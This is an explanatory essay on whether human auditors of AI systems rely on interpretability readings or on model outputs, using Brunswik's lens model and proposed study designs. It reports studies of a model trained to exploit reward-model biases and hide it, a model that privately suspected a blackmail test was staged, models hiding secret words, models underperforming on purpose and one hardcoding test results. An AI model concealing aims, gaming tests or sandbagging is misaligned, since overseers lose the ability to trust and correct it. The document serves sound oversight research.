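# Do human overseers use interpretability evidence or fall back on model outputs?

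## What does it mean for an overseer to use interpretability evidence?

An overseer is a person who must judge whether others can rely on an AI system or on one of its answers. An overseer who investigates a whole system is an auditor. Overseers mostly look at output evidence, which is anything the system says or does that an outsider can see. Interpretability evidence is information that researchers' tools compute from a model's internals, the numbers it works with between reading a question and writing a reply. People who receive both kinds of evidence may not use both to reach their verdicts.

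For example, researchers at Anthropic trained a small version of Claude, the company's language model, to seek high scores from a reward model, a program that grades a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, including one for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. When asked for a recipe, this model may add chocolate where it does not belong, which is odd but harmless. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated the model's internal activity into English as it answered. In the successful investigations, some of the translations described the chocolate as a case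 of "known reward model biases".

The auditor in that experiment was an AI agent. A person in its place would have many harmless answers from the model and a few lines of machine-written text suggesting a hidden aim, and would have to decide whether the model has one. It does, because the researchers planted it, but the auditor would not know that. The auditor would also have a decent reason to doubt the text, because the same kind of tool also produces false statements. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, includes a reading that falsely claimed a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

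### Why outputs and internals can disagree

Developers train models largely by rewarding their outputs, so training shapes the internals only indirectly. Many internal computations can produce the same acceptable answer, and nobody can tell from the transcript alone which one the model used.

Sometimes an internal reading changes what an output is evidence for without contradicting it. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude Opus 4.6 resorts to blackmail when it learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, the model declined, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion that the situation was staged. But the internal reading included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that reading is right, the transcript shows the auditor how the model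 behaves when it thinks it is being tested, but not how it would behave if it thought the situation was real.

The other source of disagreement between interpretability evidence and a model's output is an incorrect reading from the interpretability tool. When the two conflict, an auditor usually cannot tell by inspection which one is misleading.

Interpretability evidence is useful to an overseer when a model's outputs are misleading, because an internal reading that agrees with honest outputs changes nothing. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that people most need interpretability tools when no other method can check the answer, which is also when it is hard to know how far to trust the tools.

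### What the tools show

The most familiar kind of interpretability evidence is feature attribution, a score or heat map showing how much each part of an input affected the output. For example, when a bank's model turns down a loan, the display might highlight the applicant's income. Attribution does not describe anything the model represents between the input and the output.

Activation readers turn a language model's activations into labels or sentences. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). Three types of activation reader are relevant here.

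A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a weighted sum of a few items from a dictionary it learned in training. The items have no names, so a researcher or another model has to label each one by looking at the texts that trigger it most strongly. The overseer sees a list of these labels, such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications".

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used about a million examples to train theirs to answer questions about a model's instructions, do yes-or-no classification tasks, and guess the words before or after the activations. They tested it on, among others, a model that plays the game Taboo by hinting at a secret word without stating it. The oracle could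 sometimes name the word even though it never appeared in the model's replies. But it also often guessed wrong, and because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty, it tended to answer anyway.

A natural-language autoencoder, the tool in the chocolate case, describes an activation without being given a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts it with a sparse autoencoder by noting that ordinary English replaces the learned dictionary. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, writes a description of a single activation. Another copy, the reconstructor, uses only that description to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version. Researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy. Fraser-Taliente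 and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8. This objective does not reward a description for being true, or even readable. The descriptions are readable because both copies first learn from summaries that Claude wrote, and because a penalty discourages drifting away from normal text.

Critics suspect that both oracles and natural-language autoencoders perform text inversion, meaning that they recover the surrounding text from the activation and then comment on that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists this among the reasons why oracles are hard to evaluate. An overseer could mistake such a reading for independent confirmation when it only repeats the transcript. Some evidence suggests that text inversion does not fully explain the readings. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on models that each concealed one of three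 words (moon, ship or snow). The right word appeared in the readings at 14% to 27% of positions. The three versions of each base model received the same prompt, so text inversion could not have produced a different answer for each.

### A model's own reasons are outputs too

The explanations a language model gives when asked are model outputs, not interpretability evidence. So is a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that many models write before or alongside an answer. The model generates both in the same way as the rest of its text, and training that teaches it to conceal an aim in its answers can also teach it to conceal that aim in its explanations. Whether an explanation counts as interpretability evidence depends on where its information comes from. A natural-language autoencoder's description also explains in English prose, but it counts because the tool computes it from the model's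 activations.

Even an honest model may only be making an informed guess about itself. In the same 2026 work, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access to their own workings. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Earlier experiments by other groups gave mixed results, so the question remains open. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model questioned after the fact may draw new inferences from the whole conversation, so its answer may describe something that played no part when it acted.

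Written reasons can still be useful. Across the blackmail test as a whole, the model's written text revealed a suspicion of being tested more often than the internal readings did, apparently because the researchers took those readings from only fifty of the several thousand tokens in each response. An auditor would have caught more cases in that test by reading the transcripts.

### Access, influence and benefit

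"The auditors used interpretability tools" can mean that they had access to the tools, that the tools influenced their verdicts, or that the tools made their verdicts more accurate. Suppose an auditor must sort twenty models into safe and unsafe, and gets fourteen right from transcripts alone. The auditor then sees a panel of internal readings as well. If all twenty verdicts stay the same, the auditor had access to the readings, but they did not influence the verdicts. If the auditor changes two verdicts from wrong to right and two from right to wrong, the readings had influence, but the score is still fourteen. The evidence has improved the auditor's judgment only if the good changes outnumber the bad. For example, three corrections and one new error would raise the score to sixteen.

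Verdicts are a coarse measure of influence, because an interpretability reading may make an auditor more confident in a verdict without changing it. This doesn't help if confidence rises as much for wrong verdicts as for right ones.

Both gaps turn up in experiments with AI agents. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI auditor various extra tools for finding planted behaviours in language models. The auditor never called one of these, a tool for making the model continue raw text, in two thirds of the runs that offered it. That tool works on outputs, but the gap between having a tool and using it is the same. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests of activation readers, the readings changed an AI predictor's answers but did not improve its accuracy, because the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they were misleading or beside the point. A company that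 reports only that its auditors had interpretability tools has not shown that the auditors used them or that the tools improved the audit.

### The lens model

Psychologists had a framework for this sort of problem long before language models existed. In the 1930s, when much research on perception dealt with illusions, the psychologist Egon Brunswik studied how people perceive things correctly in ordinary surroundings. People infer an object's size or distance from signs such as the image on the retina, none of which is fully reliable. Brunswik pictured the object as giving off many such signs and the perceiver as combining them into one judgment, roughly as a lens gathers rays of light. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues emphasize in *Brunswik's Lens Model* that the lens analogy came from his colleague Fritz Heider. Brunswik added the experiments and the numbers.

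In this framework, a cue is one piece of information that a judge could use. Cue validity is how well the cue predicts what the judge is trying to determine (Brunswik called this "ecological validity"). Cue utilization is how strongly the cue influences the judge's verdicts, which may not match its validity.

In 1955, Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, became the first to apply the model outside perception. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) describe the study in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. Ten clinicians estimated the IQ of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the weight each clinician gave to each cue with how well that cue predicted measured IQ. Some clinicians relied on invalid cues and others neglected valid ones. When clinicians also had the record of what patients had said during the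 test, the median correlation between estimates and measured IQ rose from 0.47 to 0.64.

When applied to AI oversight, the lens model treats whether the AI has a hidden aim as the truth, its answers, written reasons and the tools' reports as the cues, and the auditor's verdict as the judgment. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) adapts the lens model to people judging AI systems. It argues that accuracy depends on whether relevant cues exist and are available, and then on whether the person detects and uses them. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. An equation that Hammond helped develop after the original lens model breaks the model into measurable parts.

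### When overseers fall back on outputs

If auditors with full access to internal readings keep reaching the verdicts they would have reached from outputs alone, they may be failing to use good evidence, or they may be responding sensibly to weak evidence. Brunswik allowed for both. In a 1956 passage that Kaufmann and colleagues quote, he attributed errors of judgment partly to "the organism as an imperfect machine", but more fundamentally to the unreliability of the cues.

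An overseer can waste good evidence. One of the models in Sheshadri and colleagues' set cheats at impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The label about input and output formats in competitive programming, given earlier as an example, came from this model. It was a strong lead, but the AI auditors who had it kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. They lacked the right hypothesis and did not form one from the evidence. A human auditor could easily get stuck at the same point.

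The Anthropic researchers who build natural-language autoencoders do not take the readings at face value. They look for recurring themes rather than single claims, and try to confirm a finding by other means before they trust it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) cut the number of false claims, but also found that longer training can make these tools worse at some auditing tasks, so an overseer cannot assume that the most heavily trained version is the most reliable. An accurate reading can still be useless if it repeats what the transcript already shows. Such a reading has no incremental validity, meaning that it adds nothing to prediction once the other cues are known.

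An auditor who negligently gives little weight to useful interpretability readings looks the same from the outside as one who prudently gives little weight to readings that would add nothing. Telling them apart requires measuring both how useful the readings were on those cases and how much weight the auditor gave them.

Both descriptions could fit the same person. A cue's validity depends on the set of cases, which is why Brunswik insisted that experiments sample the situations they mean to describe. An overseer who spends years on models with honest outputs may correctly learn that readings of a model's internals rarely change the answer. Applying the same habit to the one model that conceals something would be a serious mistake. This is an inference from the framework, and nobody seems to have tested it on auditors.

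Very little has been tested on human auditors, and there appears to be no published lens-model study of people working with the internals of language models. Sheshadri and colleagues mention two auditing games with human teams. In one, three of four teams found a planted objective; in the other, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that were underperforming on purpose. Such games need skilled people with time to spare, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer, so researchers have largely turned to AI auditors, which they can rerun. How an AI agent weighs evidence is only a hint about how a person would. Experiments that show people feature attributions do test human judgment, but mostly with simpler systems. Lens-model studies of clinicians or weather forecasters use a suitable method, but on tasks far removed from auditing a language model. Researchers plant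 hidden aims in the audited models so that they can check the auditors' answers, but planting them by narrow training may leave traces that are easier to read than those of an aim that arose by itself.

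## How can one measure which evidence a judge relies on?

A researcher can find out which evidence an auditor relies on by collecting the auditor's verdicts on many cases and working out which cues predict them. Psychologists call this judgment analysis, or policy capturing. Each verdict and cue needs a numerical score. In an AI audit, the auditor might rate each system from 0 (nothing hidden) to 100 (certainly hiding something). Other people would separately score in advance how suspicious the system's transcripts and internal readings look.

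### Two regressions and one equation

A regression finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of cues as close as possible to some target. Lens-model researchers run two regressions on the same cases with the same cues:

truth = (weight × output cue) + (weight × internal cue) + residual

verdict = (weight × output cue) + (weight × internal cue) + residual

The weights in the truth regression measure how strongly each cue predicts the truth when the other cue is held constant, and the weights in the verdict regression measure how much the auditor's verdict changes with each cue. The residual is whatever the weighted cues don't predict.

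In 1964 Hursch, Hammond and Hursch showed how the two regressions together determine a judge's accuracy, and in the same year Tucker proposed an alternative formulation. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, a review of five decades of lens-model studies, use Tucker's version:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

- r_a, achievement, is the correlation between the auditor's verdicts and the truth.
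- R_e, predictability, is the correlation between the truth and the predictions of the truth regression. It depends on the cues and the cases, so an auditor cannot raise it by trying harder.
- R_s, consistency, is the correlation between the auditor's verdicts and the predictions of the verdict regression. An auditor who gives different verdicts on identical evidence has a low R_s.
- G, matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It equals 1 when the auditor weights the cues in the right proportions.
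- C is the correlation between the two residuals.

C rises above 0 when the auditor picks up something true that the regressions miss. This might be a cue that the researcher never recorded, such as an evasive tone, or a pattern that a weighted sum cannot express, such as an alarming reading that matters only when the transcript also contains a lie. If C is 0, achievement equals G × R_e × R_s, so a low value for any one of them makes achievement low.

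Every term is a correlation, so the equation does not measure bias. An auditor who rates every system 30 points too high gets the same r_a as one who rates them all correctly, but would raise far more false alarms. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) points to a longer version of the equation that includes bias. Another method, *Error Parsing*, uses absolute differences instead of correlations.

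### A worked example

Suppose an audit has two uncorrelated cues, and that the cues, the truth and the verdicts are all standardized to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the truth regression, the output cue has a weight of 0.3 and the internal reading has a weight of 0.6. The auditor gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.1, respectively. C is 0.

When cues are uncorrelated, their squared weights add up to the share of variance they explain. For the truth this is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45, so R_e is √0.45, or 0.67. For the auditor it is 0.7² + 0.1² = 0.50, so R_s is √0.50, or 0.71. G is the sum of the products of each cue's two weights, divided by R_e × R_s, which is (0.21 + 0.06) / 0.47, or 0.57. Achievement is then 0.57 × 0.67 × 0.71, or 0.27.

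This auditor has more to gain from reweighting the evidence than from becoming more consistent. The auditor would reach 0.47 by weighting the cues in the right proportions, even while remaining just as inconsistent, but only 0.38 by applying the current, wrong weights with perfect consistency.

In the same example, if the researcher had left the internal reading out of both regressions, achievement would still be 0.27, but 0.21 would come from the output cue and 0.06 from the residuals, with C at about 0.09. A small positive C can be the only sign that the judge used evidence the researcher didn't measure.

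### Why the cues have to disagree

Transcripts and internal readings will often support the same conclusion, because a system that behaves badly usually looks bad internally too. Suppose the two cues correlate at 0.8 and all the weights stay the same.

| | Uncorrelated cues | Cues correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability (R_e) | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Consistency (R_s) | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Matching (G) | 0.57 | 0.94 |
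| Achievement (r_a) | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Achievement if matching were perfect | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of the internal reading with the verdict | 0.10 | 0.66 |

The auditor still almost ignores the internal reading, but now this lowers achievement by only 0.04 instead of 0.20. Someone looking at G or accuracy would conclude that the auditor handles the evidence well. The plain correlation between reading and verdict is even more misleading. It would be 0.56 for an auditor who never opened the readings, because the outputs contain most of the same information.

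A test can therefore barely detect that a judge neglects internal evidence unless it includes cases where the cues disagree. Such cases become scarce as the correlation between the cues rises. If both cues follow a normal distribution, they differ by more than one standard deviation in about 48% of cases when they are uncorrelated, but only about 11% when they correlate at 0.8. In a set of 80 cases, that would reduce the number of informative cases from about 38 to about nine.

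A researcher who compares auditors across different sets of cases should report raw regression weights, which give the expected change in a rating per unit of a cue. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* reports an experiment that estimated how much weight 14 people gave each cue under three patterns of correlation between the cues. The raw weights did not change significantly across the patterns, but simple correlations and standardized weights did.

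One can also compare the two lists of weights directly. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) does this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. In the worked example, cosine similarity is 0.57 whether or not the cues correlate, while G rises from 0.57 to 0.94 when they do. Cosine similarity is therefore better for detecting that an auditor's policy is wrong, while G is better for judging whether the error matters on a given set of cases.

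Weller and Barkett applied the method to language models acting as judges. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts, so Weller and Barkett used logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes. On 600 applications for consumer credit, five models were between 44% and 54% accurate, but the share of applicants they rated as good risks ranged from 5.5% to 68%. No one could have told from the accuracy scores how differently the models decided. The study tested only language models, but human auditors with similar scores could differ just as much.

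### How many cases a study needs

The precision of an estimated weight depends on how many cases the auditor judges, how consistent the auditor is, and how strongly the cues correlate. With two standardized cues, the standard error of a weight, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is

√( (1 − R_s²) / ((n − 3)(1 − r²)) )

where n is the number of cases and r is the correlation between the cues. With 80 cases and R_s² = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.08 for uncorrelated cues and 0.13 for cues that correlate at 0.8.

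The auditor in the example gives the internal reading a weight of 0.1. An estimate of 0.1 would have a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.26 if the cues were uncorrelated, and from −0.17 to 0.37 if their correlation were 0.8. The researcher could not tell an auditor who ignores the readings from one who gives them moderate weight. The study would need roughly 395 cases per auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting a true weight of 0.1 with uncorrelated cues, and nearly 1,100 at a correlation of 0.8.

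Those numbers are well above normal practice. In *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (2007), Beckstead cites one methodologist's recommendation of at least 50 cases and another's of 80 or 90. Most judges can get through 40 to 75 cases an hour when each case is a short profile with a handful of numbers, but an auditor needs far longer to read a set of transcripts.

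A study with too few cases can fail to detect the influence of evidence on a judge and wrongly conclude that the judge ignores it. Beckstead's best example involves seven livestock experts who judged the breeding quality of pigs. Researchers counted an average of 10.1 significant cues out of 11 when the experts made 128 judgments from written descriptions, but only 0.9 when they made 16 judgments from photographs. The original researchers thought the experts used less information with the photographs. But in 35 of the 77 combinations of judge and cue, the cue had a stronger relationship with the judgments in the photograph condition. Most of these relationships could not reach significance with only 16 judgments. A study that reports "no significant effect of interpretability evidence" on a few auditors could be making the same mistake, so it should give the interval around its estimate of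 the evidence's weight.

### Why asking the auditor is not enough

Auditors may not accurately report what they relied on, although asking them would be much easier than inferring it from their judgments. Beckstead describes it as widely accepted that people have poor insight into how much weight they give each cue, and that they tend to report using more cues than regressions show.

Doherty and colleagues give two examples from working life. In one, after a three-month strike at Dow Chemical in 1971, negotiators from both sides re-enacted the bargaining and rated 25 possible contracts. The weights they said they gave to wages, contract length and the other issues did not closely match the weights in their ratings. They were also wrongly confident that they understood the other side's priorities. In the other, university staff assigned salaries to written profiles of colleagues. For all 40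 who also stated their weights, the regression weights predicted their decisions on new profiles better than the stated weights did.

People do better when they only have to recognize their own weights. In one experiment that both papers discuss, seven of 11 students picked their own policy out of a set of 40. Doherty and colleagues compare this to recognizing one's own face without being able to describe it. Beckstead finds the result less impressive because the researchers had replaced non-significant weights with zeros, most of the students said they had looked for the zeros, and the number of zeros depended partly on an arbitrary threshold.

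The strongest evidence for self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between the weights a person reported and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all those choices and had money at stake. Only 40% of participants had weighed all the attributes linearly. Earlier researchers assumed that everybody did, so they may have underestimated people's self-knowledge.

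Auditors may well be less accurate in reporting what they rely on. People choosing a home report their own preferences over attributes that the experimenters have listed, whereas an auditor estimates a fact, often from long and messy material, and may respond to something nobody listed, such as how fluent a reading sounds. Even reports of preferences are not always that accurate. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, 16% of the choices would have been different if parents had used the weights they reported.

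*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) comes closer to AI oversight. It analyses a public dataset in which 1,396 people stated how much seven qualities of AI responses, such as factuality and safety, mattered to them, and then rated responses from 21 language models. People who prioritized a quality favoured responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality, but not responses that scored higher on a text measure of it. So a mismatch between what people report and what they do can come from the researcher's measurements as well as from poor insight. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, similarly argues that the researcher has to recover one policy from the judgments and another from the judge's description, and that either attempt can go wrong.

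Chen and colleagues also found that specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings. An auditor's answer to "which line in the readings changed your mind about this system?" is therefore probably more informative than a general statement about relying on interpretability. But auditors may say they used an expensive new tool because they feel they ought to have. A study should record the reasons auditors give, but should not substitute those reasons for their verdicts.

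### A direct study of auditors

To measure reliance directly, researchers would plant a hidden aim in some systems and leave others alone, so that they know each system's true status. For each case, they would give human auditors a dossier of transcripts and internal readings. Several dossiers from the same system would not be fully independent, since a quirk of that system could affect them all. This makes it hard to reach 80 independent cases, let alone 395.

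People outside the study would score the cues in each dossier. They should score the transcripts and the readings separately, without seeing one while scoring the other, because an overall impression could otherwise affect both scores. Given what Chen and colleagues found about text measures, the scorers should also have roughly the same background as the auditors, so that a reading they score as alarming is one an auditor would find alarming.

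The set needs plenty of conflict cases, in which a clean transcript comes with an alarming reading or a suspicious transcript with a reassuring one. The readings should be right in some of these cases and wrong in others. If they were always right, the auditors could learn to follow them without weighing them against the transcripts.

Auditors would first give a probability and a yes-or-no verdict from the transcripts alone, then answer again after seeing the interpretability readings. The difference between the two answers shows how much an auditor's judgment changed on that case. But people also change their minds just from looking twice, so a comparison group should get a second look at the transcripts without the readings. Others may stick to their first answer because they have committed to it, so a third group should see the transcripts and readings together from the start.

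On a random share of cases, the auditor would see sham readings taken from another system. Shuffling readings at random would make the shams too easy to spot, since a reading about chocolate could appear beside a transcript about tax law. A better sham comes from a system with the opposite status answering the same prompt. The sham and genuine readings should also look equally alarming. If the shams move verdicts as much as the genuine readings do on average, the panel's presence or authoritative tone may explain the effect. Even a careful auditor cannot tell that a plausible sham is false, and will reasonably follow it on a single case. The genuine readings are useful evidence if they make verdicts more accurate across many cases and the shams do not.

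If auditors know that some readings are shams, they will probably trust all of them less, which changes what the study is measuring. But withholding this deceives them, at least until the study ends. One compromise is to tell everyone beforehand that readings can be wrong, which is also true of the genuine ones, and to explain the shams afterwards.

Software logs can record whether an auditor opened the readings and how long they kept them open, and an eye tracker can record which lines they looked at. An auditor who never looked at a reading cannot have used it, so these records help separate evidence auditors missed from evidence they saw and discounted.

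| Did auditors look at the readings? | Effect on verdicts | Effect on accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | None | None | They had access but did not use it |
| Usually | None | None | They read the evidence and discounted it |
| Usually | Similar for genuine and sham readings | None with either | They responded to the panel, or the genuine readings were no more informative |
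| Usually | Clear with genuine readings | Better with genuine readings only | They used valid evidence |

When auditors discount the readings, the internal cue's weight in the truth regression shows whether they were prudent or wasted good evidence.

### What regression weights leave out

Regression weights describe a judge's verdicts, but the judge may not reach those verdicts by anything like a weighted sum. Doherty and colleagues accept this but argue that the models are still useful, because they predict a judge's decisions on new cases and people can often recognize the results as their own. This is a fair defence if the goal is to know which evidence affects verdicts, but it is weaker when cues work in combination. Kaufmann and colleagues note that if a judge does not simply add cues together, it may be difficult or impossible to assess the importance of any one of them.

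An auditor may look at the readings only when a transcript seems odd. A single weight for the readings would then average cases where they mattered a great deal with cases where they did not matter at all. The researcher can add an interaction term for the two cues and check whether it improves predictions on held-out cases, but this requires even more cases.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that information from AI shapes people's reasoning in specific ways, beyond whether they accept a recommendation. For example, an auditor might see reward models mentioned in an internal reading and ask the system about them. A suspicious answer may then settle the verdict. A regression that includes both cues would give most of the weight to the answer, which is output evidence, even though the auditor would not have asked the question without the reading.

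Randomly assigning interpretability readings to some auditors and not others helps measure how the readings affect verdicts. If all the auditors can question the system, the difference between the groups includes the effect of any new questions the readings prompt. Giving auditors fixed dossiers measures the more direct effect of a reading on a verdict. A good study would do both, because a tool that changes what auditors ask can be valuable even if they never cite it as a reason for their verdicts.

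Real auditors also look for their own cues, whereas most lens-model studies give participants the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth compared the two kinds of study and found about the same matching and consistency, but C averaged 0.13 when judges had to find or infer the cues and 0.03 when they received them. They take the higher C as a sign that judges were using information that the researchers had left out of their models. Researchers should expect the same in an audit study with free investigation, so they would have to log every query the auditor makes and every reading the auditor opens. They should also analyse the search separately, since an auditor who misses the revealing reading needs different help from one who finds it but disregards it.

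### Whether the cases resemble real ones

A set of cases with many conflicts makes neglect visible, but it breaks Brunswik's rule about sampling because it may not resemble an auditor's normal work. In *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) found nine studies that compared judgments on representative and unrepresentative cases, with mixed results. In one, the weights on two cues differed between the conditions, but both sets of weights predicted new judgments equally well. Another was the study of pigs, and Beckstead showed that much of the apparent difference there could come from the number of judgments.

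Research on overconfidence shows that a selected set of questions can make reasonable people look overconfident. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment in which people answered general-knowledge questions and stated how confident they were. When the researchers drew questions about German cities at random, people were right 71.7% of the time and their average confidence was 70.8%. On a set not drawn at random, they were right 52.9% of the time and their average confidence was 66.7%. In the same way, auditors who have learned that transcripts are usually reliable would look foolish on cases chosen so that the transcripts mislead.

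Researchers can use two sets of cases, one realistic and one in which the interpretability evidence conflicts with the model's outputs, and report the results separately. Auditors would judge the realistic set first, so that the conflict cases do not change how they approach it. The realistic set estimates how well auditors do in their normal work, and the conflict set estimates how they weigh the evidence when it disagrees with the outputs. Nobody knows how often deployed systems hide something, so the realistic set would have to assume a rate. Researchers could recalculate the results for several assumed rates.

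Brunswik's approach also suggests a field study. Over four weeks, an experimenter interrupted a student at 180 random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. A researcher could similarly interrupt auditors at work and record their current verdict and the evidence they have seen so far. In most real audits nobody knows the truth, so the researcher could not calculate r_a or G. The researcher could still calculate R_s and the auditor's weights, because the verdict regression does not require knowing the truth.

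### Measuring the value of unused information

Decision theory offers another approach, which measures how much better a judge's decisions could be with a given piece of evidence. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, start with a payoff for each combination of decision and truth. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows all the probabilities and always picks the option with the highest expected payoff. R(V) is the expected payoff this decision-maker would get from seeing only the evidence V. If D stands for a real person's decisions, the value that V could still add is

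R(D and V together) − R(D alone)

Agent-complementary information value is based on the idea that if a person has used some information, their decisions should vary with it from case to case.

Here is an invented example with one point for each correct verdict. An auditor judges 100 systems, half of which have a hidden aim, and gets 70 right from the transcripts: 35 hidden aims flagged and 35 harmless systems cleared. The internal readings then raise an alarm on some of the systems:

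| Auditor's verdict | Reading | Hidden aim | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Alarm | 26 | 7 |
| Flagged | Quiet | 9 | 8 |
| Cleared | Alarm | 12 | 4 |
| Cleared | Quiet | 3 | 31 |

The ideal decision-maker would overrule the auditor only on the 16 systems that the auditor cleared but the reading flagged. This would correct 12 verdicts and make four correct ones wrong, raising the auditor's score by eight points to 78. The readings alone would score 77, which is 27 points better than guessing. They add much less to the auditor's score because the auditor already knew most of what they show from the transcripts.

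*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates standalone value from marginal value in the same way, and points out that an AI system's standalone value can rise just because it gets better at using information the human already has. An activation reader that only got better at text inversion would be an example. Marginal value can also be larger than standalone value if two pieces of evidence are informative only in combination.

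Guo and colleagues warn that a low complementary value can mean either that the evidence is of little use or that the person has already used it. The before-and-after design can distinguish these cases. If the readings could add eight points to the auditor's first verdicts and could still add eight to the final ones, the auditor has used none of their value. If the value drops from eight to one, the auditor has used most of it. If it was near zero from the start, there was little to use.

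Unlike the lens model, value-of-information measures do not assume that auditors add up cues, and they let researchers set payoffs that make a missed hidden aim count as much worse than a false alarm. However, they do not show whether an auditor's errors come from bad weights or from inconsistency, which the lens model equation separates. They can also require more data when the evidence is complex. With free text, researchers have to train an algorithm to predict the truth from it, and on a few dozen audits the algorithm may find chance patterns. Even in the simple example, the whole gain of eight points depends on 16 systems.

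People may also be unable to gain as much from the evidence as the value-of-information measure implies. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) acknowledges that the method calculates what an ideal decision-maker could gain. In an experiment by Guo and colleagues, however, crowdworkers improved more with the help of AI models that had more complementary information. The measure therefore predicted who would benefit, although crowdworkers on a short task are very different from auditors of language models. The two methods work well together on the same data because the value-of-information measure shows how much value an auditor left unused, and the regressions help to explain why.

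### Obstacles in practice

Researchers have already run comparable experiments, called "human uplift studies", which measure how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, usually by giving a random half of the participants access. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had conducted such studies. Most of the difficulties the experts described would also affect a study of auditors.

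Recruitment would be one of the hardest problems. One expert wanted practising lawyers but settled for law students because lawyers' time costs too much, and skilled AI auditors are also scarce and expensive. Lens-model studies can use fewer participants because they analyse each judge separately over many cases. The studies that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed averaged 19 participants with 88 judgments each, while the median uplift study in the interviews had 110 participants. A dozen auditors with two free days each might be enough to estimate the average weight they give each kind of evidence, though the estimates for individuals would be rough. Auditors' experience with AI tools would also vary, and someone who has never seen a natural-language autoencoder may ignore it only because they do not know how to read it, so some practice beforehand would help.

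The experts also worried that participants could not be blind to whether they had AI help, so their expectations might affect the results. Sham readings address this better than is possible in most uplift studies, because every auditor sees a panel without knowing whether its contents are genuine. Companies also frequently update their models during a study without announcing it. Fixed dossiers avoid this problem because the researchers save the transcripts and readings in advance. If auditors may question a live system, the researchers need a guarantee that its version will not change.

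Contamination would be harder to prevent. Participants in a control group may secretly use AI tools, and an auditor with a long transcript to read has an obvious reason to paste it into a chatbot. The chatbot's summary would then be a strong cue that the researchers had no record of. The experts suggest measures such as providing restricted laptops and letting participants admit to cheating after the study without penalty.

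Finally, researchers cannot easily repeat a human study whenever a new model comes out. They would have to recruit new participants, because the old ones have seen the cases, and by then auditors may be more familiar with the tools. The measured weight of internal readings would therefore describe particular auditors using a particular tool at one time. If the researchers keep the dossiers, they can at least run a new tool on the same systems and recalculate how much its readings could have added to the verdicts they already have.

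## What have lens-model studies of other judges found?

People in lens-model studies mostly weight the evidence fairly well, especially when there are only a few cues. A 2007 working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth covers 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, including forecasting hail, diagnosing pneumonia and selecting life insurance salesmen. Achievement averaged 0.55, matching 0.81, predictability 0.79 and consistency 0.80. The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks from 86 articles, and the corresponding averages are 0.56, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81.

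Ignoring C, perfect weights would raise the 2007 average for achievement to about 0.63, and perfect consistency to about 0.64. A typical judge therefore loses about as much accuracy from inconsistency as from imperfect weights.

The averages probably overstate how well people who audit AI systems would do. In most of the tasks, participants worked through several blocks of cases and could learn as they went. Their achievement averaged 0.60, and matching was 0.85. In tasks without that opportunity, achievement averaged 0.44 and matching was 0.70. An auditor who rarely finds out whether a verdict was right is closer to the second group.

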